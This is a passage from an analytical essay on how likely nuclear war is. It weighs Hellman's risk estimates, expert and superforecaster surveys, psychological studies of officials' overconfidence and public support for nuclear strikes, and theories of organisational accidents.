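Analysts need more evidence than survival to narrow their estimate. Hellman borrows probabilistic risk assessment from engineering. Engineers list the chains of events that could lead to a disaster and use records of partial failures to estimate how often each step occurs. He compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. A long run of tails reveals little about the coin, but watching how it lands reveals more. If it teetered on its edge before falling on tails in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, war was probably not a remote possibility.

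His engineering example is the Concorde. The supersonic airliner had no fatal accidents before July 2000, so it appeared safer than ordinary jets. Then one crashed, and because Concordes had made so few flights, a single crash gave them the worst record of any airliner. The accident began when a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst. The burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down.

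The whole chain had never happened before, but its first two steps had. Concorde tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the probability of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have grounded Concorde before the crash.

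He first applied the method to nuclear war in 2008, in a model that Baum and colleagues describe. The model has four steps: an event that could set off a crisis like the Cuban one, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. From the historical record, he estimated that these initial events occur at a rate of 6 percent a year and that a third of them lead to a crisis, or about one crisis every fifty years. There is no record for the last two steps, so he gave each a chance of between 10 and 50 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent from this kind of crisis alone.

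His later figure of about 1 percent comes from a simpler argument that sets two bounds. He thinks the yearly risk is probably below 10 percent, because the world had by then survived 66 years of deterrence. He also thinks it is probably above 0.1 percent, because a risk that low would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before there was a significant chance that civilisation would be destroyed. One major crisis in 66 years suggests fifteen in a thousand years, and he expects at least one of them would lead to nuclear war. He therefore settles on 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, which he takes to cover anything from a third of 1 percent to 3 percent.

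The upper bound is sound, as the table at the start of this section shows, but the lower bound is not. Someone who expects one of the fifteen crises to end in war has no reason to reject a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, because that risk already gives a 63 percent chance of nuclear war within a thousand years.

The crises alone do not account for Hellman's 1 percent either. If one occurs every 66 years and has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the range Hellman gives, the yearly risk is between 0.15 and 0.76 percent. With Bundy's estimate of one in 100 for the Cuban crisis, it is 0.015 percent. Other dangers, such as smaller crises and false alarms in calm periods, could make up the difference. Hellman lists some smaller crises and suggests that experts could estimate their danger, but he gives no figures himself.

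The rate of major crises is very uncertain because the sample contains only one. A 95 percent confidence interval for one event in 71 years runs from one crisis in about 2,800 years to one in about 13. Baum and colleagues made a similar criticism of the 2008 model, which relied on only three events that could have set off a crisis. If history had gone slightly differently, there might have been one such event, or five, and the estimate would have changed.

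The odds for the later steps are even rougher. In 1999, NATO and Russian troops both moved to occupy the airport at Pristina in Kosovo. A British general refused an order from his American superior because he feared it would start a fight with the Russians. Hellman suggests 50 percent as an initial estimate of the chance that another officer in the British general's place would have obeyed, since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. He used similar reasoning for the submarine B-59. But two people are too few to support this estimate, and the American general would not have had to carry out the order himself.

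Hellman also proposes using war games to estimate the probability of the steps that have never occurred. In 2018 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a game that ended in global nuclear war. But governments keep most such results secret, and players know that nobody will die if they misjudge.

The Concorde comparison is weaker than it looks for the same reasons. Engineers could count tyre failures because tyres burst often and in much the same way, whereas major nuclear crises are rare and differ from one another. Hellman himself notes that it is often hard to tell which of two crises was more dangerous.

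Hellman has a much stronger case in his dispute with Schlesinger, because he needs only to show that the risk is far above the one in a hundred million he considers acceptable. Even the figure based on Bundy's estimate is about 15,000 times that level. Anyone claiming that the risk is as low as Hellman demands would have to argue that crises like the Cuban one carried almost no danger.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

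An estimate based on crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis leaves out the other ways a nuclear war could start. Baum and colleagues tried to list them all and arrived at 14 scenarios in two main branches.

In one branch, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because it faces some other threat. The threat may be a conventional war that the government is fighting directly, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting. Each may escalate intentionally or inadvertently, which makes six scenarios. In the other branch, a government strikes first because it wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these scenarios begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a scientific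 rocket launch, a human mistake or a technical fault.

The total rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two branches:

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that such a threat provokes one. λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs about a nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

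History provides a good deal of evidence about how often these events begin. One dataset contains 60 historical incidents, including the 1945 bombings. In 1960 the rising moon caused a new American radar in Greenland to report a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Officers doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. During the Cuban crisis, a bear intruding at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, set off an alarm that sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin as an order to launch. Nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway before anybody corrected the mistake.

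But the authors do not give a total. To calculate one, they would have to say how close each incident came to nuclear war, and they note that experts such as Lewis and Tertrais disagree completely about that. Any figure would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong, though they think researchers could eventually calculate the probability. The number of incidents under each scenario is also an unreliable guide to how often that scenario occurs, because the authors searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than for others.

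Barrett and colleagues (2013) use a related model that multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that American officers pass a warning up through each of their conferences to the president, and then by the chance that the president orders a launch. Officers held the early conferences often enough to provide data, but as of 1980 they had never held the one that includes the president, so there was no record from which to estimate the final step.

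### Asking the experts

Researchers can also ask well-informed people to estimate the risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest such survey. The participants were 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In the spring of 2024 they estimated the chance that, by the centenary of the Hiroshima bombing in 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

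The median expert said 5 percent, or about 0.24 percent a year. The median superforecaster said 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public gave a median of 10 percent. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 percent, or about 0.05 to 1 percent a year. Hellman's estimate is near the top of that range, and the superforecasters' median is at the bottom. The comparison with Hellman's estimate is only approximate because he estimated the risk of a major nuclear war, without setting a minimum number of deaths.

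Earlier surveys asked about different events, and Williams and colleagues converted the results of several into yearly rates. The 2022 figures come from a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Year | Event | Group | Median | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29 percent | 0.68 percent |
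| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the world population by at least a tenth by 2100 | 12 experts | 8 percent | 0.11 percent |
| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts | 5 percent | 0.24 percent |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1 percent | 0.05 percent |

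Much of the variation probably comes from the questions asking about different events, since a single nuclear attack is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. All the medians are far above one in a hundred million.

The 2024 respondents thought the risk would change with events. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the chance of a nuclear catastrophe and that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would triple it. When asked which conflict was most likely to cause a catastrophe, respondents put Russia and NATO first but spread the risk fairly evenly across five pairs of adversaries.

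Few of the survey's participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, partly because the questions were only in English, and most of the experts worked in universities or think tanks. The forecasts are also not independent of the survival record, since participants who gave low figures often pointed out that nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945. An analyst who treated the forecasts and the 71 years without nuclear war as separate evidence would therefore count the same fact twice.

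In October 2025, at the Harvard Kennedy School seminar *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), Alexander Sorg presented an article on what appears to be the same survey. The medians were still 5 and 1 percent. If it is the same survey, the forecasts predate the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the wars with Iran and the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces.

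### Why nobody can check the forecasts

The usual test of forecasters is their calibration, the match between their stated confidence and their accuracy. If a forecaster gives many events a 5 percent chance, about one in twenty should happen. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, point out that this test would need many cases of nuclear use and near misses, and nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises.

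Waiting until 2045 will do little to show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. The experts give a 95 percent chance that no nuclear catastrophe will happen by then, and the superforecasters give 99 percent, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.04 to one. A catastrophe would favour the experts by five to one, but it would still be a single event. The ten-year forecast from 2005 has already expired without a nuclear attack, but the experts who made it had given that outcome an 80 percent chance, so it does not show that they were wrong.

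The superforecasters' track record is mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months. *Long range subjective probability* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides a rare test over longer periods, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is some reason to listen to nuclear experts on nuclear questions, although a government's progress towards a bomb is much slower and easier to follow than the outbreak of a nuclear war.

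Instead of waiting to see whose forecasts came true, Williams and colleagues asked each participant to predict the median expert's answers, because people who do this well have also tended to be accurate on other geopolitical questions. Superforecasters were better at predicting the experts' median for a nuclear catastrophe, while experts were better at predicting their colleagues' answers about events up to 2030. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for questions whose answers are so far off. Someone can also predict the experts' answers well when the experts themselves have misjudged the danger.

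Estimates sometimes differ far more than these medians suggest. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging "from zero to certainty".

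Kwong and colleagues wanted to know whether people would agree more if they considered a specific crisis one step at a time, as in an accident chain. In 2024 they held three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 nuclear experts, country specialists, forecasters and others. Each hypothetical crisis was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate through five further thresholds, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear strike on an American state.

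Their answers were much further apart than those in the 2024 survey. For one crisis with China, estimates of the chance of a strike on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were replayed once a second, an all-out nuclear war would occur after about eleven seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Some of this spread comes from multiplying the chances of the five steps. A person who gives each step a 10 percent chance gets a total of one in 100,000, while a person who gives each step 1 percent gets one in ten billion. Breaking a risk into steps makes people state their assumptions, but it also compounds their differences. Participants' type of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

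The participants' estimates also implied surprising confidence about how a war would unfold. The model allowed sixteen routes from the initial crisis to a strike on an American state. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that such a war would follow the route that participant considered most likely. Yet participants disagreed about which route that was, choosing five to eight different ones for each crisis, and most had stressed in discussion how hard it is to predict escalation.

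## Do the people who make these decisions reason badly in predictable ways?

The 2024 workshop participants' faith in conflicting routes to nuclear war looks like overconfidence, which means being more certain of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists can predict errors of this kind. They matter more to the pessimistic argument than random slips do, because a second officer will often catch a random slip but may well make the same predictable error.

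### What officials think they know

The best direct evidence comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), for which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four colleges for senior officers and officials, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Nearly three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. The colleges included the survey in their courses, so in most cohorts more than 90 percent of students took part.

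Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman collected 63,130 of these judgements and used them to check the officials' calibration.

The officials were overconfident. Statements they thought were 90 percent likely to be true were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they thought were 10 percent likely were true about 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some answered in words instead of numbers, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Overconfidence appeared in all nineteen cohorts and among both soldiers and civilians,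 and it was if anything worse for forecasts.

The officials could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman scored each judgement by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of the officials would have done better by always answering 50 percent.

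They were also too ready to believe the statements in front of them. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two such versions should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 pairs of questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent in 244 of them. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false. An officer with this bias will be too ready to believe that missiles on a warning screen are real.

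But Friedman acknowledges that these were quick survey answers, and he had no record of how the same people judge when a real decision depends on it. Analysts working in their own field have done better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied Canadian intelligence forecasts. Friedman reports that the 1,514 forecasts, all from the Middle East division, were underconfident, so the analysts knew more than they claimed to. Mandel and Barnes add in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the analysts were more underconfident on harder questions. Friedman also cites Nicholas Miller, who analysed 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in US intelligence estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that agencies may make their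 analysts underconfident if they only tell them to beware of overconfidence.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated, which *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links to how often they find out whether they were right. Officers at a warning centre are in a somewhat similar position, since they see many alarms and soon learn that each was false. A president who has to judge whether an attack is real has probably never faced the question before, has only minutes to answer it and may not get a second try. Friedman's officials, who guessed quickly at unfamiliar questions, seem a better guide to how that president would judge than the Canadian analysts.

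### How confidence outruns accuracy

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, the political psychologist Rose McDermott describes four biases that affect nuclear decisions. One is overconfidence, which she attributes partly to a lack of feedback and partly to how easily people think of reasons why they are right. In war games that she and her colleagues ran, the more overconfident players were more likely to attack, because they expected to win.

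Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, estimated that the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was about zero. He can't be blamed for not knowing about the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, but his estimate made no allowance for what he might not know.

Overconfident people also tend to neglect base rates, or how often something happens in general. Suppose a real attack comes once a century and an equally convincing false alarm comes once a year. Any one warning then has a 1 in 101 chance of being real. The officers who doubted the moonrise alarm of 1960 reasoned well because they weighed the radar's report against how unlikely an attack was that day.

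The planning fallacy is a tendency to expect one's own plans to take less time, cost less and succeed more often than similar plans have in the past. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but do not make this mistake about other people's tasks. They picture the plan for their own work and forget how long such work took them before. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win the war in Ukraine in three days. The invasion's failure led to the nuclear scare of autumn 2022, so a misjudgement about a conventional war can create a nuclear crisis that the leader who made it never planned for.

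McDermott's third bias, the illusion of validity, makes people trust a prediction because the information behind it forms a coherent story. Interviewers, for example, remain confident in their impressions of job candidates even when they know research shows such impressions are unreliable. In a 1989 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, people rated a nuclear war arising from a NATO-Soviet conflict as more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. This can't be right, since the second category includes the first, but the more specific version described how the war would start. Kennedy's advisers may have made a similar mistake in 1962 when they settled on Berlin as the reason for the Soviet missiles, an explanation that fit what they knew.

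### Do the biases favour hawks?

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that the best-known biases tend to make hawkish advice more persuasive than it deserves. Leaders exaggerate how hostile their opponents are, are overconfident about winning wars and are too reluctant to make concessions. People will often risk a larger loss to avoid accepting a certain one, which can keep a losing government in a war. People also devalue an offer because of who made it. Kahneman and Renshon describe an experiment in which Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers told them that Palestinians had written it.

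McDermott explains the exaggerated hostility by people's tendency to blame their own bad behaviour on circumstances and an opponent's on character. Kennedy's advisers did something like this when they convinced themselves that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were fundamentally different from the American missiles in Turkey. Soviet intelligence did it too when it mistakenly reported during Able Archer that American forces had gone on alert, at least if fear of American intentions led to the error.

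Kahneman and Renshon's argument does not show that hawks are usually wrong. An opponent may really be hostile, and a government that corrects too far for these biases will be slow to recognise a real threat. The argument also concerns the quality of advice in general, but nuclear weapons change what the advice is about. A leader who overestimates an enemy's hostility has a reason to strike first if that could succeed, but a reason to be careful if it would certainly bring retaliation.

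### Who would use the bomb?

Scholars long studied the "nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons, mainly in governments. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested it on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked people to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. When both were equally likely to work, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Many of these people evidently saw nuclear weapons as a tool to judge by its results.

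Sagan and Valentino's next experiment, in 2017, used a harsher scenario. The United States could either continue a ground war in Iran, losing 20,000 American troops before it eventually won, or end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that around 56 percent of participants approved of the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and around 48 percent when it would kill two million. About 59 percent said they would support a president who ordered either strike.

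Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, put versions of this scenario to 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024. They varied the number of American troops who would die in the ground war, and told half the participants that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and the other half two million. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 was about 14 percent when the scenario gave no figure for troop losses and 50 percent when 40,000 troops would die. More than one person in five chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 troops. Overall, multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty lowered support only from 31.6 to 27.6 percent.

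The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this insensitivity psychic numbing. One death is vivid, but each additional death stirs less feeling and so seems to matter less. The researchers also tested this with troop losses, and fewer people supported a strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that cut them from 8,000 to none, although both would save 8,000 soldiers.

Numbing only partly explains why 100 soldiers could outweigh 100,000 civilians. McDermott's fourth bias, the prominence effect, may explain the rest. People who have to justify a decision tend to pick the option that is best on the value they find easiest to defend, which is usually protecting their own side. In Slovic's study, protecting the troops was the main reason for choosing the bomb. Even someone who has thought it through and believes a government owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians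 should still care a good deal whether 100,000 or two million civilians die.

The order in which participants saw the options also affected their choice, which is harder to defend. Later in the survey, everybody chose among the same three options, which were the ground war, the smaller nuclear strike and the larger one. Of those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32.2 percent now chose one of the nuclear options, compared with 40 percent of those who had first considered the larger strike. The difference arose mostly because the smaller strike now looked like a lesser evil to the second group, and one participant called it "kind of like a bargain".

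Participants' personality predicted their support for a strike better than their party did. The researchers asked about the death penalty, abortion, gun control and five other subjects to measure how punitive each participant was. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely to support a strike as the least punitive. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats, but among highly punitive participants, about 47 percent of each party supported it. If leaders vary as much, the chance that a crisis ends in the use of nuclear weapons will depend heavily on who is in office.

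Other evidence suggests that the public is somewhat less reckless than these results imply. About 70 percent of all the choices in Slovic's study were for the ground war. The scenario also left out the strongest reason for restraint, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) summarises an experiment by Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells in which support for a strike fell when people were given an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation or a vivid account of the strike's effects. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment in Russia that found no significant change in support for nuclear strikes on NATO after the invasion of Ukraine, despite years of official threats.

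People also have no single fixed opinion for a survey to uncover. Ordinary polls and scenario experiments give different results. *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025), which surveyed Italians, argues that polls capture reasoned opinions while scenarios capture emotional attitudes. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Sagan and Valentino's later research found that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they meet in press reports. In a crisis, people would have both reasoned opinions and emotional reactions, and they would hear many arguments.

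### When the number is everybody

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks that numbing should be worst for catastrophes that could end civilisation. His main example of scope neglect, the failure to adjust a judgement to the size of what is at stake, was a study in which people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky suspected that extinction is even harder to think about clearly, because people who hear the word shift into a different frame of mind and entertain ideas about the end of humanity that they would never apply to the death of a child.

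In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States viewed extinction. They used a version of Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most participants wanted to prevent extinction but did not see it as uniquely bad. Unlike Parfit, they thought that going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead was a greater loss than going from 80 percent dead to extinction.

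The majority's answer is not necessarily an error, since somebody who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing by it can reasonably agree. But more participants gave Parfit's answer when the question was about zebras, or when the researchers reminded them to consider the long-term consequences. Many had apparently been thinking only about the immediate deaths. A government that reasons in the same way will treat an existential catastrophe as a somewhat larger ordinary disaster and, if Parfit is right, will spend too little on preventing it.

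### Fifteen minutes

Unlike Slovic's participants, an American president facing a warning of attack would have to decide quickly. McDermott uses Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast, intuitive and emotional, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. System 1 works well for most purposes, but time pressure makes people rely on it even for problems that require statistics and careful comparison. The Cuban missile crisis is consistent with this, since Kennedy's advisers needed days of discussion to move from favouring bombing to favouring a blockade.

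Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a physicist who works on arms control, used a virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, to try to recreate the pressure a president would face. The participant plays the president and learns that nuclear missiles appear to be heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has fifteen minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says the researchers ran the simulation in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Kütt told a reporter in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most people picked an option that escalated the war and very few declined to respond. Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide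 rationally in that position.

Choosing to retaliate does not by itself show bad reasoning, because deterrence rests on the promise to retaliate. A separate experiment by Weiner gives better evidence of bad reasoning. She found that more people chose not to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching. Those who changed their answer had mostly been picking the strike with the fewest casualties. A president is always free not to launch, so listing that option should make no difference. The change in answers suggests that some people had wanted restraint all along but, under pressure, did not think to ask for it.

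Emotion is a further problem, and Pauly and McDermott place it at the centre of nuclear bargaining. They start with Schelling's image of two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to push the other off, because both would die, but either can move closer to the edge and make a slip more likely. Schelling's followers treated the slip as an accident that leads to disaster without a leader choosing it. Pauly and McDermott object that after almost any accident, a leader still has to decide how to respond, as Kennedy did when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. Anger, humiliation and fear can affect that decision, and people differ greatly in how well they control these emotions.

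On this account, a nuclear threat is believable partly because nobody can be sure that the person making it will stay rational. Perfectly self-controlled leaders would be safer, but nobody would fear their threats. Unreliable judgement is therefore hard to get rid of, because governments that compete by making nuclear threats benefit from it.

### From the laboratory to the launch decision

Most participants in these studies were members of the public, students or mid-career officials, and none of them commanded nuclear weapons. Logan (2025) ran the same kind of experiment in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* and found that US military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the American public to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons also answered more like the officers and strategists. So Slovic's percentages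 almost certainly overstate how many senior officials would choose to use nuclear weapons.

Public opinion can still influence them indirectly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American government employees considered a hypothetical Iranian chemical attack. When they read that the public favoured a nuclear response, they were significantly more willing to endorse one. In a scenario about retaliating against a North Korean nuclear strike, the effect appeared only among British officials.

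Experience and training can also override a bias that shows up in a survey. The bias towards false positives that Friedman found did not lead the officers on duty in 1979, 1980 and 1983 to believe the attack warnings on their screens, because they had other sensors to consult or, in Petrov's case, firm expectations about what a real attack would look like. Researchers also expected intelligence analysts to look only for evidence that confirms their beliefs, but *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that experiments on British analysts found little sign of this.

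Some of these biases could make war less likely. Vivid stories made Plous's participants think nuclear war was more likely, which might make a leader more careful. Seeing two nuclear strikes side by side led 59 of Slovic's participants to switch to the ground war. McDermott stresses that these habits of mind evolved because they usually served people well. Confidence, for example, attracts allies and can persuade an enemy to back down without a fight. But she worries that habits which help on average can be ruinous when a single failure is irreversible.

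Knowing the size of a bias is not enough to calculate the rate of catastrophic error, which also depends on how often the bias affects a decision. Suppose a president would launch only when at least 90 percent sure that an attack was under way, and was as badly calibrated as Friedman's officials were at 90 percent. The president would be wrong 43 percent of the times they became that sure. If that happened once in 50 years, the chance of a mistaken launch would be almost 0.9 percent a year. If it happened once in 5,000 years, the chance would be a hundred times lower. Psychology can't tell us which frequency is closer to the truth, and history offers little help, since no public record shows a president ever becoming that sure. The 43 percent is also a rough guess, because many of the statements in Friedman's study were true, whereas every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false.

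The research strongly supports the third premise of the pessimistic argument, that the people in charge misjudge at some rate. It also shows that they share some of their errors, which makes adding more people of the same kind a weaker safeguard. But we cannot tell from it how high the yearly risk is.

### Leaders whom nobody contradicts

McDermott thinks the biases are most dangerous in personalist regimes, where power rests with one person more than with a party, an army or a set of offices. Such leaders have no coalition to persuade, so they have little need for the slow, deliberate reasoning that persuasion requires. Advisers chosen for loyalty rarely deliver bad news, and may fear for their lives if they do. The problem is worse when leaders won power by trusting instinct over evidence, because they have had years of apparent proof that instinct works. McDermott takes this last point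 from the political scientist Stephen Rosen.

She also questions whether fear of retaliation would restrain every such leader. It might not restrain one who was dying, or one too arrogant to believe the enemy could strike back. These examples are hypothetical, and a dictator who has spent decades staying alive and in power usually has strong reasons to avoid nuclear war. North Korea's leaders have had nuclear weapons since 2006 and have not used them in war.

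The evidence for her argument is better on how wars start. In a 2012 study that McDermott cites, Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships were more likely to start military conflicts than civilian regimes in which other members of the elite could hold the leader to account. Putin's invasion of Ukraine fits the pattern. But institutions don't guarantee careful thought. The United States had a free press, an elected legislature and a large professional intelligence service when it invaded Iraq in 2003, yet the administration of George W. Bush, Friedman's example of leaders who trusted their intuition, devoted little systematic effort to the invasion's long-term risks.

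These constraints also matter less when there is less time to decide. An American president considering war has to deal with Congress, allies and public opinion, but after a warning of attack the president decides alone within minutes, and is then hardly more constrained than a dictator.

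## Do institutions correct human error or add to it?

A president warned of an attack has only minutes to decide how to respond, but the armed forces and the civilians who oversee them have years to decide how warnings reach the president, how many people must agree before a missile is launched, and whether missiles need to be kept ready at all. If they use those years well, the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument could be false even though individuals reason as badly as psychologists have found. Sociologists and engineers who study dangerous industries have debated since the 1980s how far organisations can compensate for individuals' poor reasoning.

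### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Some pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The industry afterwards started new training and improved its equipment and designs. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* calls these steps useful but minor.

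Perrow thought them minor because he traced such accidents to two properties of the whole system. One is interactive complexity, where the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. The other is tight coupling, where steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anybody to stop and think. In a system with both, small faults will sometimes combine faster than people can work out what is going wrong. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it is inherent in the system, not because it happens often. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for hospital safety staff, states the theory in terms close to the pessimistic argument, saying that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever steps people take to prevent it.

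Perrow also thought no way of organising the work could solve the problem. As Soule (2020) explains, tight coupling requires central authority and unquestioning obedience to procedures, while complexity requires operators who are free to respond to what they see. Petrov faced this conflict in 1983, when he was instructed to pass on a warning he had good reason to doubt.

The optimists began by studying organisations that seemed to defy this theory. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues looked at air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where serious accidents were much rarer than the hazards would suggest. They credited technical skill, backup systems, constant training and a culture that treats small failures as warnings. On a carrier's deck, even a very junior sailor can call off a landing. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the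 political scientist Scott Sagan's description of high-reliability theorists, who believe that a well-designed organisation can make up for its members' weaknesses and do not assume that people are perfectly rational.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both Perrow's normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow had classed nuclear weapons, airliners and missile warning among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He had ranked manufacturing among the safest, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems complex partly because they had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

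The optimists' examples were also weak evidence, because the systems they studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors so that they have time to correct mistakes. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a pilot who could not land on the ship could land elsewhere. These successes therefore show little about what a good safety culture can do when there is no slack.

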